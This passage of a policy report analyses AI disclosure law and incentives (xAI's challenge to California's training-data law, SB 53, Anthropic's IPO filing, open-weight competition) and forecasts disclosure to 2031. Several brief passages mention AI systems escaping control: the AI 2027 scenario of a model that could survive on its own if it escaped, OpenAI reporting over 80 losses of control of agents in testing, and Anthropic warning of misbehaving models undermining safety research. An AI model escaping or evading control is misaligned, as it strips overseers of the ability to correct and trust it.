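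The first concerns free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and xAI says California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that the law is closely tailored to a compelling interest. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* adds that xAI considers the exemptions discriminatory because they let makers of military models withhold information that makers of creative-writing models must disclose.

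xAI also calls the law unconstitutionally vague, because a developer can't tell how much detail will satisfy it. Finally, it argues that trade secrets are property and that compulsory publication would destroy them, which would be a taking under the Fifth Amendment. As evidence that training data is valuable, xAI cites confidentiality orders from lawsuits involving OpenAI and Perplexity, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The secrecy that AI companies obtained from judges in earlier cases has thus become an argument against publishing anything.

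California replied that the law requires only factual, commercial information and no trade secrets. In its July brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state said the facts help consumers choose between models and called this "classic commercial speech". Courts give governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other kinds.

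Both sides make arguments that are hard to reconcile. xAI says it can't tell what the law requires, but also that complying would destroy its secrets, even though it has already published a summary that reveals very little. California justifies the law mainly by its benefit to consumers and says general descriptions are enough, but the more general the descriptions are, the less they help anyone compare models.

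On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction, finding that xAI was unlikely to win. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must directly serve a substantial public interest without going much further than necessary. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI had not supported its takings claim with proof of unique datasets, sizes or methods whose value disclosure would destroy. Bernal agreed that xAI had a right to sue, since the state had not promised not to enforce the law against it.

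xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of disclosure from a group that usually defends speakers against the government. It argues that the companies control almost all information about how their systems work, and that people need some of it to make informed choices as consumers and citizens.

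The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but the judges' reasoning could affect other disclosure laws.

| Possible ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on SB 53 and similar laws |
|---|---|---|
| xAI loses because the summaries are factual commercial speech | Stays in force on firmer ground | Protects factual reports, but helps less with frameworks, which express judgements about risk |
| xAI loses because its evidence is thin | Stays in force, but a better-prepared company could try again | Little |
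| xAI wins under strict scrutiny | California can't enforce it against xAI for now, and other developers would probably sue | Puts other public-disclosure laws in the western states at risk |
| xAI wins because the law is vague | Legislators could replace the summary with exact questions | Little for laws that define their terms |
| xAI wins on trade secrets | Legislators would probably add an exemption | Little for SB 53, which already allows redactions |

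Two earlier cases suggest that SB 53's safety frameworks may be more vulnerable to legal challenge than training-data summaries. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The court held that the law compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. According to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026), in November 2025 the court temporarily blocked a California law that requires companies to report climate-related financial risk, but allowed a companion law on emissions reporting to proceed. A safety framework looks more like a report on risk, while the token count in a training-data summary looks more like an emissions figure.

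If California loses because its law is too vague, it could copy the European form, and disclosure might even increase in the end. A loss under strict scrutiny would instead encourage legislators to rely on confidential reports to the state, which are probably easier to defend in court than compulsory public statements.

### New York and the attempt to override state laws

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the duty to publish a safety framework. The New York law is stricter in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and a repeated violation can bring a $3 million penalty. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. A ruling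 for xAI wouldn't bind federal courts in New York, which is in a different circuit.

Congress could override both states but has so far declined. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order asked officials to identify laws that compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment, as xAI argues AB 2013 does. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

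An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a statute, a valid federal regulation or a win in court. Under SB 53, California can let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, even if the reports never go to the state. A weaker federal standard would do more damage to disclosure if Congress made it override state law, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

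The companies' position is mixed. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, but in late September top executives from AI companies met Trump to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The main bills before Congress in early December 2026 go beyond disclosure. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies,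 though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Each bill would greatly increase what the government knows, but the public would learn more only if the regulator or the companies had to publish their findings.

### Government access before release

The federal government already sees some models before the public does. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*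 (2026) concludes that companies now face licensing in practice.

The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore don't know which tests officials run, what result would delay a model, or what the companies hand over. Freedom-of-information requests may not help much, because federal agencies can withhold confidential commercial information and the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption broadly in 2019.

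This kind of access can reveal more than any document. A government tester can question the model directly, try attacks that would be unsafe to publish, and compare several companies' models using the same method. There is a case for keeping some test results private, but not the framework's rules, because knowing how long a review lasts or who conducts it wouldn't help an attacker.

If the framework lets officials delay a release, a company gains more from answering their questions than from adding detail to its system card. But the public documents haven't shrunk so far. OpenAI's card for Astra and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon both appeared after the June order and cover severe risks at length. SB 53 would also stop large developers from replacing public risk summaries with a private federal briefing, unless Congress overrode it.

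WilmerHale reports that two California laws enacted in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system of AI audits by independent organisations, similar to those in Connecticut and Virginia. Auditors and federal testers could both improve public disclosure if companies published the conclusions they reached as well as their names. The government has kept secret the terms that determine whether a lab may publish the federal testers' findings.

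## Customers, investors and open-weight competitors

Neither federal nor California law requires a lab to publish its flagship model's parameter count or training computation. A lab might still publish them if secrecy drove away customers or investors, or if open-weight competitors made its secrets less valuable. The 2025 Index offers some evidence, because its 13 companies sell to different buyers and release their models in different ways. The table gives averages for several overlapping groups, calculated from the companies' final scores. The last column excludes IBM, whose score of 95 raises four of these averages.

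| Group | Companies | Average | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to businesses | 4 | 68.0 | 59.0 |
| Hybrid (businesses and consumers) | 7 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Sell to consumers | 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Open weights | 5 | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| Closed weights | 8 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 5 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Not members | 8 | 42.1 | 34.6 |
| Listed on a stock exchange in 2025 | 5 | 46.4 | 34.3 |
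| Not listed | 8 | 37.1 | 37.1 |

### Do business customers make developers more open?

The widest gap is between developers that sell to businesses and the rest. Business-focused developers earned about five times as many points on upstream indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. If the model reproduces a copyrighted novel or gives dangerous advice, customers may blame the company that built the product. That company therefore has more reason to ask about training data, risk tests and safeguards than someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals.

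The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) are all among the four business-focused developers. Four companies picked at random would have had a 1.4% chance of including all three. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the researchers also grouped the companies in half a dozen other ways, and with enough groupings one will probably look striking by chance.

Companies also choose their business model, so something else about them could explain the gap. All four business-focused developers wrote their own reports for the Index, which tends to raise a score, while only two of the seven hybrids did (Google and OpenAI, with an average score of 38). The gap between business-focused and hybrid developers is 38 points across all companies and 30 points among those that wrote their own reports. A scoring rule may also help business-focused developers. On some indicators, a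 company earns the point by saying that another party holds the information, and IBM and Writer explain that they can't see much of what their customers do with their models.

Amazon is the exception among the business-focused companies, with a score of only 39. It counts as business-focused because it sold access to its model, Nova Premier, without offering a consumer app. It earned 17% of the points for data acquisition, none for data properties and 11% for computing power. Google, a hybrid, earned 33%, 0% and 11% in the same categories.

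Amazon and Google received the same result on 82 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85. If each company's points had been spread randomly across the indicators, either pair would have matched on about 52. Some of the extra agreement is expected, since nearly every company passes the easiest indicators and fails the hardest. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Meta, the fifth member in the study, matched each of them on fewer than 70. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

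Amazon's similarity to Google suggests that a developer's size and market position affect disclosure more than whom it sells to. A small supplier such as Writer has to persuade cautious companies to trust it, and disclosure is a fairly easy way to do so. Most of Amazon's customers already use its cloud, so it probably has less need to win their trust this way.

Anthropic provides a better test because its revenue is now public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. About 80% of it came from businesses, although the Index calls Anthropic a hybrid because it has both a consumer app and an interface for developers. Many of these business customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. They could easily have spent less or left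 because Anthropic says almost nothing about its training data and computing power, but they bought far more.

Buyers may still have cared about disclosure, but no supplier both disclosed its inputs fully and offered a model as capable as Claude. They seem to care about how their own data is handled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions problems with data retention on Claude Fable among the reasons Anthropic lost ground to competitors in the third quarter. A retention policy affects customers every day, unlike the number of tokens in the training data, which rarely affects them.

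### What buyers receive privately

Large buyers can get information that the public can't. Anthropic and OpenAI run online portals where business customers can request security audits and similar documents, some only after signing a confidentiality agreement. Since 2023, several leading developers have also promised in their contracts to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. A customer with that promise has less need to know which books the developer used, because the developer will pay if a claim succeeds. These promises have limits and exceptions, but they reduce a risk that is expected to make business customers demand openness.

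Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to move customers to multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel by offering lower prices. Buyers have good reason to ask hard questions before signing such a contract and enough influence to get answers, but they lose much of that influence afterwards. Longer contracts will therefore probably increase private disclosure to customers without adding anything to public system cards.

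The US government is a large buyer that sets out its requirements in public. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December the Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memorandum M-26-04, to obtain at least four things from a supplier:

- an acceptable-use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
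- a way for users to report bad outputs

Agencies can ask for more, including information about training and the results of bias tests, but under the memorandum they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The system cards that leading labs already publish probably meet the second requirement. So the rules give labs another reason to keep publishing cards, but no reason to add parameter counts. Labs can give an agency any further answers without publishing them.

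The best-known dispute between the government and an AI supplier was about how a model could be used, not about disclosure. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its filing to go public that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, which would again be private.

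### What Anthropic told investors

Being listed on a stock market had no obvious effect on disclosure in the 2025 Index. Excluding IBM, listed companies scored slightly lower on average than unlisted ones. Large companies can report AI costs together with other spending. Alphabet, for example, groups the cost of developing its general AI models with some central corporate costs. Google told the researchers that publishing the total cost of a model would reveal highly confidential business information.

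A company that sells only AI can't hide its costs in this way. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. The filing contains figures that Anthropic had kept out of its system cards. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic had scored zero for computing power. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it had answered only that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantages.

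Outsiders can use the new figure to set a rough upper limit on Anthropic's training computation. If the company had spent all $9.7 billion on chips at $2 an hour, it would have bought 4.85 billion chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, those chips would have performed about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, or 70 times the threshold in California's SB 53. The price and speed are assumptions, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The total also covers failed experiments, tests and several models, so outsiders can't use it to work out the computation for any one model, and it would not count towards the forecast's test for input recovery.

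The filing also shows how much computing power Anthropic expects to need. Kahn puts its commitments to cloud companies at $475 billion or more, and the total including chip leases at up to $750 billion. Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres. Anthropic published this information because it wanted to sell shares, even though competitors would have liked to know it.

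One company's filing can also reveal information that another has kept private. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, published its prospectus in May 2026 and listed in June. The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at a data centre in Memphis, and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt by the investment platform Augment to reconstruct Anthropic's filing before it was public, describes this contract as Anthropic's largest known one. Anthropic's own filing became public five months after SpaceX's.

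Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027. Its filing could show how much it spends on research computing, which would let investors compare it with Anthropic for the first time. The public may not see the filing until shortly before the sale, because a company can submit drafts confidentially and does not have to publish them until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June, and no public filing had appeared by 6 September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

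A company has strong reasons to make these numbers accurate. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or incomplete registration statement and recover their losses, which for a company of Anthropic's size could run to many billions of dollars. By comparison, SB 53 caps the penalty for a misleading statement at $1 million. But the SEC does not vouch for the contents, and Anthropic states on the cover of its filing that calling them SEC-approved would be a crime.

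### What investors don't need to know

Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of the filing to risks. Nolan reports several warnings about the company's own models, which write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic tells investors that misbehaving models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Insurers' limits help show who would pay for a disaster, which system cards don't cover.

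The length of these warnings is a poor guide to how much they reveal. A company protects itself from lawsuits by listing everything that might go wrong, and it doesn't have to say how likely any of it is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 contains much more information about what the company's models have done.

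Securities law requires a company to disclose what matters to investors, which leaves out a lot that matters to others. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of professional skills. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms and so has an interest in the idea, but the criticism of the law is sound. For example, the use of one novelist's book in a training dataset of millions creates too small a financial risk to interest a shareholder, unless thousands of novelists sue together.

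The law also doesn't require facts about individual models, such as parameter counts or sources of training data. A company that has to file an important contract can black out terms that it keeps confidential and that investors don't need. Accounting rules will require Anthropic to report its revenue from the United States and from any foreign country that accounts for a material share. This will help outsiders judge where people use Claude, but revenue is only a rough guide to use, and the forecast's test for usage recovery also requires totals by purpose.

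Once it is listed, Anthropic will also have to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That is faster than SB 53's 15 days, and the report is public. However, the rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information, so it might not apply if Anthropic's AI agents attacked someone else's. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and a listed company has many more potential plaintiffs. It will probably publish more financial detail each quarter and choose its words about safety more carefully.

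### Open weights without open data

In the 2025 Index, developers with open weights averaged 50 and those with closed weights averaged 35. The difference was largest on upstream indicators. Among the open developers, IBM and AI21 averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. Without Writer, the closed developers also averaged 30, so the three best-known open developers disclosed about as much overall as most of their closed competitors.

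But they disclosed different things. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned 75% of the points for basic information about the model, while Google and OpenAI earned none. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and study its architecture, so a company can't release weights and keep those secret. All three also disclosed the size of their training data. But they earned no points for usage data, and Alibaba earned none for risks or for monitoring after release. Some of these gaps exist because a company can't monitor a model on other people's computers as closely as one it runs itself. It could still test the model for risks before releasing it.

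Technical reports add to what the weights reveal. The table compares documents from three developers. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, published its GLM-5 report in February 2026. Nvidia published its Nemotron 3 Nano report in December 2025.

| Information | GLM-5 report (Z.ai) | Nemotron 3 Nano report (Nvidia) | GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 744 billion, of which 40 billion are active at a time | 31.6 billion, of which 3.2 billion are active | Not given |
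| Training tokens | 28.5 trillion | 25 trillion | Not given |
| Data mixture | Types of source, without a full breakdown | Shares by category | Not given |
| Training data to download | No | Much of it | No |
| Tests for severe risks | Little | Little | Extensive |

With the first two rows, a reader can estimate GLM-5's training computation using the same method as for GPT-3. Multiplying 40 billion active parameters by 28.5 trillion tokens, with six operations for each pairing, gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 22 times GPT-3's total. Z.ai's report gives two of the four figures in the forecast's test for input recovery, and the test would be met if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed as much about their flagship models. Yet Z.ai received a D for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's safety-focused study.

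Z.ai listed in Hong Kong a month before it released GLM-5, so going public doesn't necessarily stop a developer from publishing weights and methods, but one example isn't enough to conclude that a listing has no effect on disclosure.

Nvidia discloses the most of the three. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses Nvidia's Nemotron models to show that openness is a matter of degree, since the company releases much but not all of its training data. Because Nvidia sells chips, it has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI would.

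OpenAI also discloses more when it has less to lose. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It described their architecture in detail and said the larger one took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train, a figure it has not published for any recent flagship model. The gpt-oss models were well behind OpenAI's best, so the difference fits the theory that disclosure harms a company much more as the secret becomes more valuable. Even for these models, OpenAI described the training data only as "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

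### A lead of about three months

The value of a closed lab's secrets depends partly on how far behind its competitors are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights in November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

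Other measures give similar results. Mozilla used the length of the tasks that models can complete to calculate a lag of about 4.4 months, and it cites an Epoch AI average of about four months. All these comparisons leave out the labs' unreleased models, so the true lag may be longer.

A short lead gives closed labs a reason to hide their current methods. If publishing a training method let competitors catch up 30 days sooner, a lab with a one-year lead would lose 8% of it, while a lab with a 93-day lead would lose about a third. The lead also helps labs charge more for their models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They describe a widespread fear that models will become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the closed labs' profit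 margins. Labs facing that risk will keep secret whatever still makes their models better.

A short lead over open-weight competitors could also encourage openness, because a lab's secrets go out of date sooner. Labs could also compete on trust by reporting risks more fully than open-weight developers do.

The record suggests that competition from open-weight models encourages closed labs to keep their inputs secret. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure, so closed labs have faced close competition for more than two years. They have not resumed publishing parameter counts or data mixtures since then, even for models they have retired. Their risk reports have grown, but incidents and new laws explain that at least as well as competition, since open-weight developers report little about severe risks and so put no pressure on closed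 labs to say more. If open-weight models stay three to six months behind, competition from them will probably keep closed labs secretive about inputs and have little effect on what they say about risks.

### China's draft export controls

Much of what the public knows about how to build a model close to the frontier comes from Chinese technical reports, which proposed Chinese export controls could affect. The controls, proposed on 16 October 2026, cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft applies to deploying restricted models abroad but not to foreigners using them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said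 most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

The exemption protects reports such as the one on GLM-5, but it may not protect the next one. A developer that needs even a simplified licence may delay a release or leave out the methods that officials are most likely to question. It could also publish before the final list takes effect, although ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must meanwhile register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The effect will depend on which models China restricts and how quickly officials approve applications.

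If Chinese developers published less, outsiders would lose their best source of figures on large, recent models. The forecast would not reflect this loss because it covers only three American labs. Those labs would probably not disclose more to make up for it. With fewer strong open models, they would face less pressure on prices and might extend their lead, but they would still have reason to withhold information from one another.

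## Forecasts and leading indicators for 2027 to 2031

Few published forecasts concern AI disclosure itself. The most specific is in the 2025 Index, where Wan and colleagues predict that the EU's training-data summaries will raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. They designed the 2025 data indicators to match the categories on the EU form, so a company can use much the same answers for both. In many of the areas where disclosure is worst, they do not expect market forces to improve it. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December, so the prediction is still untested.

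This forecast will probably prove correct, but the gain may be small. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points for data acquisition in 2025. The details in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra could earn it another two or three. The summary would not help with the nine indicators on computing power, because the public form doesn't cover it.

### Scenarios in which labs become more secretive

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American lab called OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, triples the pace of the company's research on algorithms. Tests show that the model might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to concentrate on using it for research. Only the immediate team, company leaders, security staff, a few dozen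 US officials and Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with British government evaluators before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the evaluators learn nothing about models it keeps in-house.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* also predicts that companies will release few new models once AI is rapidly improving AI, because they would rather spend their resources on faster progress. Labs usually publish system cards when they release models, so a lab could publish a full card for every model it sells and still disclose nothing about its best model if that model is unreleased. Risk disclosure could therefore fall without any lab changing its policy.

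Other scenarios are meant more for planning or persuasion than for forecasting. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures for testing policies and treats access to frontier models as a critical uncertainty. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing labs to be more transparent. This is a recommendation, so it doesn't show that the group expects labs to become more transparent.

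### How earlier forecasts have fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group had expected the leading lab to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the top American labs were at most about two months apart.

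The closer race makes labs less likely to hide whole models, but gives them more reason to hide their methods. A lab with a long lead can keep its best model to itself and still sell the best product on the market, but a lab only a few weeks ahead would soon lose customers if it did the same.

Secrecy also made the grading harder. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, and the group could not rule out that a lab had secretly done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's.

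So far, labs have held back models without hiding that they exist. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 but published a long system card, and its August risk report revealed a stronger, unreleased model. The restriction came nine months earlier than the similar step in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the fictional company OpenBrain withholds Agent-2. The more secretive part of the scenario starts in 2027. The AI Futures Project moved its timeline later during 2025, but in November 2026 it announced that it again expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027.

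Experts' predictions about AI are often wrong even a year ahead. The State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The share that proves correct depends on how bold the predictions are, but this record is a reason not to be confident in forecasts for 2031.

Forecasting platforms offer little on this subject. In one Metaculus question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, eight forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would report a model as "High" risk or above for persuasion by the end of 2025. But in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, so the lack of a "High" rating would not show that its models were unpersuasive. Questions that rely on a company's reports need a rule for how they resolve if the company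 stops reporting. The tests for this forecast count a missing figure as no disclosure.

### Why past scores are a poor guide

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. The Index's three averages are too few and too inconsistent to provide one, and projections from them differ too much to be worth using. The overall average rose by 3.7 points between October 2023 and December 2025, and at that rate it would reach about 51 by December 2031. At the rate it fell between the last two editions, it would reach zero in 2029. If the average for the nine companies scored in both of those editions kept falling at its own rate, it would drop from 49 to about 26.

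The labs' record on particular facts is a better starting point. Since mid-2023, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published the parameter count or training computation of any flagship model. Three labs over three and a half years make about ten lab-years without such a disclosure. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first disclosure by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record. This gives each lab a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, each year. Over five years, the chance is 35% for a given lab and 29% for at least two of the three, if they decide independently.

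For input recovery, 29% is too high. The rule assumes no prior knowledge of why labs keep these facts secret, but proprietary cost gives them a strong and lasting reason to do so. The test also requires two labs to each disclose two figures for the flagship models they offer in December 2031. However, labs watch each other closely, so one reversal could prompt another.

### Estimates for December 2031

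The probabilities below are this report's own judgements, not published figures or results from a formal model. They are based on the tests from the opening section. The last column gives the range of estimates for recovery that a well-informed person could defend on the same evidence.

| Type of disclosure | Recovers | Erodes | Stays about the same, or mixed | Range for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
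| Input | 12% | 14% | 74% | 5–25% |
| Risk | 35% | 15% | 50% | 20–50% |
| Usage | 20% | 22% | 58% | 10–35% |

**Input.** Half of the 12% probability of recovery comes from the chance that the law becomes stricter. The AI Accountability Lab says the EU's AI Office is expected to revise its form over time. A version that asked for figures instead of size ranges, and for each source's share, would supply two of the four figures in the test. However, the office chose broad ranges in 2025 and would have to reverse that decision.

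Another 3% covers voluntary disclosure by the labs. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie quotes both and suggests publishing training computation as an easy first step. Google told Wan and colleagues that it endorses a common industry method for counting computation, but it withholds the number because rivals or attackers could combine it with the parameter count, the architecture and a data summary to work out its approach. By that reasoning, better training-data summaries would make Google less willing to publish the number.

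The last 3% covers a change in competition. For example, two labs might publish the amount of training data for their flagship models and release the weights, which would reveal the parameter counts. Erosion would probably happen only if the Commission weakened the duty or stopped enforcing it, or if labs kept their flagship models off the European market.

The Index can be used for an earlier check. In 2025 the three labs averaged between 4 and 5 of the 34 upstream indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI had three at most, and Google's category scores imply a total of eight to ten. There is a 20% chance that the three labs will average at least 10 in the latest edition published by 31 December 2029. The central estimate is 7, with an 80% chance of a result between 4 and 12. If the number of indicators changes, the threshold becomes 29% of them. If no new edition includes scores for all three labs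 by then, the forecast is void.

**Risk.** Two labs would meet the test for recovery if they kept publishing risk results at release and each added a yearly count of serious incidents. They already have some of the necessary records, since OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Pressure from the states suing OpenAI could lead to regular counts, though the lawsuits also give a company reason to define "serious" narrowly. Publishing the code and prompts for a risk test would also meet the requirement, but labs have shown less interest in that.

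New laws are more likely to prevent a decline in disclosure than to force an improvement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six American state bills with three other frameworks and finds that modest bills modelled on industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. Illinois has since approved a law requiring such evaluation, so the pattern may be starting to change.

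There is a 25% probability (defensible range 12–40%) that, by 31 December 2028, at least two of the three labs will have published a count of serious incidents for a full calendar year, with a definition of "serious".

The labs have already published some of the usage data the test requires. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week and broke down that use by purpose. Anthropic publishes shares of use by task and by country but not the totals behind them. Google earned no points for usage data in the 2025 Index. Recovery therefore requires two labs to fill fairly small gaps, but no law makes them do it. Erosion is slightly more likely than recovery because a lab could end its studies by moving a few researchers to other work.

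There is a 15% chance (range 7–30%) that two of the three labs will publish a year's total messages or tokens, broken down by country, by 31 December 2029. Even then, the most disputed uses might stay hidden, because a company can't report customer activity it can't see. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes reports that connected Anthropic's technology to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used.

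None of these tests covers models that a lab uses only internally. A lab that behaved like OpenBrain could pass the risk test by publishing a detailed card for a weaker public model. Anyone scoring the forecast should also record whether each lab has published risk results for the best model its own staff use.

### How much would a court ruling and a European fine change?

Training-data disclosure could change if courts uphold AB 2013, California's training-data law, in *xAI v. Bonta*, or if the European Commission fines a company over its training-data summary. To compare the effects of these two decisions, we count disclosure as improved if, by 31 December 2029, at least two of the three labs have each published a list of the main websites they crawled. This list is already part of the EU form, but no developer had provided it as of August 2026.

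The chance that the courts uphold AB 2013 is about 70%, since xAI has already lost once. The chance that the European Commission fines a company over a summary by the end of 2029 is about 30%, because European enforcement is slow. The Commission opened a case against X under its social media rules in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company, partly over transparency failures. If the two decisions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the second column below.

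| What happens | Chance | Chance of improvement if it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 upheld and a fine | 21% | 60% | 12.6% |
| A fine only | 9% | 55% | 5.0% |
| AB 2013 upheld only | 49% | 20% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **about 30%** |

If there is either a fine or a ruling for California, but not both, the chance of improvement is about 25%. A fine raises the chance from 18% to 59%. A ruling for California raises it only from 25% to 32%, because AB 2013 requires a general summary and companies have already published summaries with little detail.

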